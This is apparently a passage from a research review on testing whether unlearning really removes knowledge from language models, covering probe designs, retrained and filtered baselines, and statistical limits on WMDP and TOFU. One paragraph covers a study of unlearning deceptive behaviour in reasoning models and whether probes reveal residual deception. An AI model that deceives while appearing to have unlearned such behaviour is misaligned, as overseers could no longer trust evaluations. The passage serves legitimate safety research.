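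The experiment is the clearest evidence here that a model can keep what it no longer expresses. However, Luo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on a narrower dataset, and developers wouldn't normally use that method to unlearn hazardous knowledge. The result also doesn't show that probe accuracy predicts how quickly suppressed behaviour returns. In a retraining test with one model, the behaviour returned more slowly after longer fine-tuning, even while the probe's accuracy was still close to 100%.

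The design requires kept and deleted items to share labels. It would suit facts such as people's birth cities, because a probe can learn the label "Paris" from people the model is meant to remember. Most WMDP questions have answers that no other question shares, so a probe trained on other subjects could not predict them.

### When no retrained model exists

If the forget set was part of the fine-tuning data, a developer can remove it and repeat only the fine-tuning, starting from the pretrained model. Yong and colleagues suggest this for large models, but note that it doesn't help when the unwanted material was in the pretraining data, as hazardous biology is. Researchers then have to use a substitute baseline.

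One substitute is a set of questions that the original model could not answer, as in Dingeto's recognition probe. But easily guessed questions tend to end up in the "known" set. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that gemma-2b-it answered 172 WMDP biology questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options, and that it answered 39 of these correctly in every order without seeing the question. A model without the knowledge would therefore probably do better on the known questions than on the unknown ones, and a researcher could mistake the difference for knowledge that survived unlearning.

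Yang and Yeung avoid this selection problem by inventing the facts and choosing which ones to teach. Their test compares how well an unlearned model predicts the forgotten facts with how well it predicts similar facts it never learned. It flagged a model that still had all the knowledge in 45 of 45 trials, and passed a retrained model in 44 of 45. But the test needs enough facts. With four forgotten facts and four that the model never learned, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Testing 20 models at once requires a p-value of 1/400 or lower, so no model could fail. With 16 facts that the model never learned, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and 498 of 820 unlearned models failed.

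Only 28% of the models that passed were equivalent, within the variation between retrainings, to a model that never learned the facts. On TOFU, all 16 unlearned models failed in every run. Yang and Yeung attribute this to the baseline rather than the models, saying that facts a model never learned don't provide a usable threshold there. This fits the evidence that even a model retrained without data about the forgotten authors can answer some questions about them.

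The control labels used to measure selectivity don't account for related knowledge or for questions that are easy to guess. For example, after the correct answers are shuffled, the longest option is no longer correct more often than the others, so any accuracy the real probe gained by choosing long options looks like knowledge.

A researcher can also train a probe on the original model and apply it, unchanged, to the unlearned one, so that the probe can't adapt to whatever traces unlearning left behind. If the probe succeeds, the unlearned model probably still represents the answers in much the same way, although the probe may be relying on correlated features or on answer options that are easy to guess. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone, because the model may now represent it differently.

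*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports probe results for two language models, QwQ and R1, on test items that each appeared under two contrasting conditions. After unlearning, a newly trained linear probe could tell the conditions apart with 93% to 99% accuracy, compared with 99% before. But at layer 56 of QwQ, the average activation for one condition moved from +176 to −171 along the direction that separated the conditions in the original model. A probe trained on the original model would probably have misclassified those activations.

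The new probe's success is also weak evidence that the deceptive behaviour survived, because the two conditions give the model different inputs. The model may encode that difference even if it would not deceive anyone. Probes trained to predict which items had triggered the unwanted behaviour in the original model did little better than guessing. The paper therefore concludes that these activations can't show whether a precursor of the behaviour remains.

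For WMDP, the closest substitute for a retrained model comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and released them publicly. They trained some on all their data and others after filtering out text related to hazardous biology. A researcher could unlearn hazardous biology from an unfiltered model and compare probes on it with the same probes on a filtered one.

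However, the filter is imprecise. The stronger version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents because O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. A filtered model may therefore lack harmless biology that an unlearned model should keep, which would make the baseline too low. The models also can't serve as a baseline for Zephyr-7B, which learned from different data. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions, only slightly above the 46% that always choosing the longest option would score. A useful comparison would have to use the 868 harder questions or ask for answers without showing the options.
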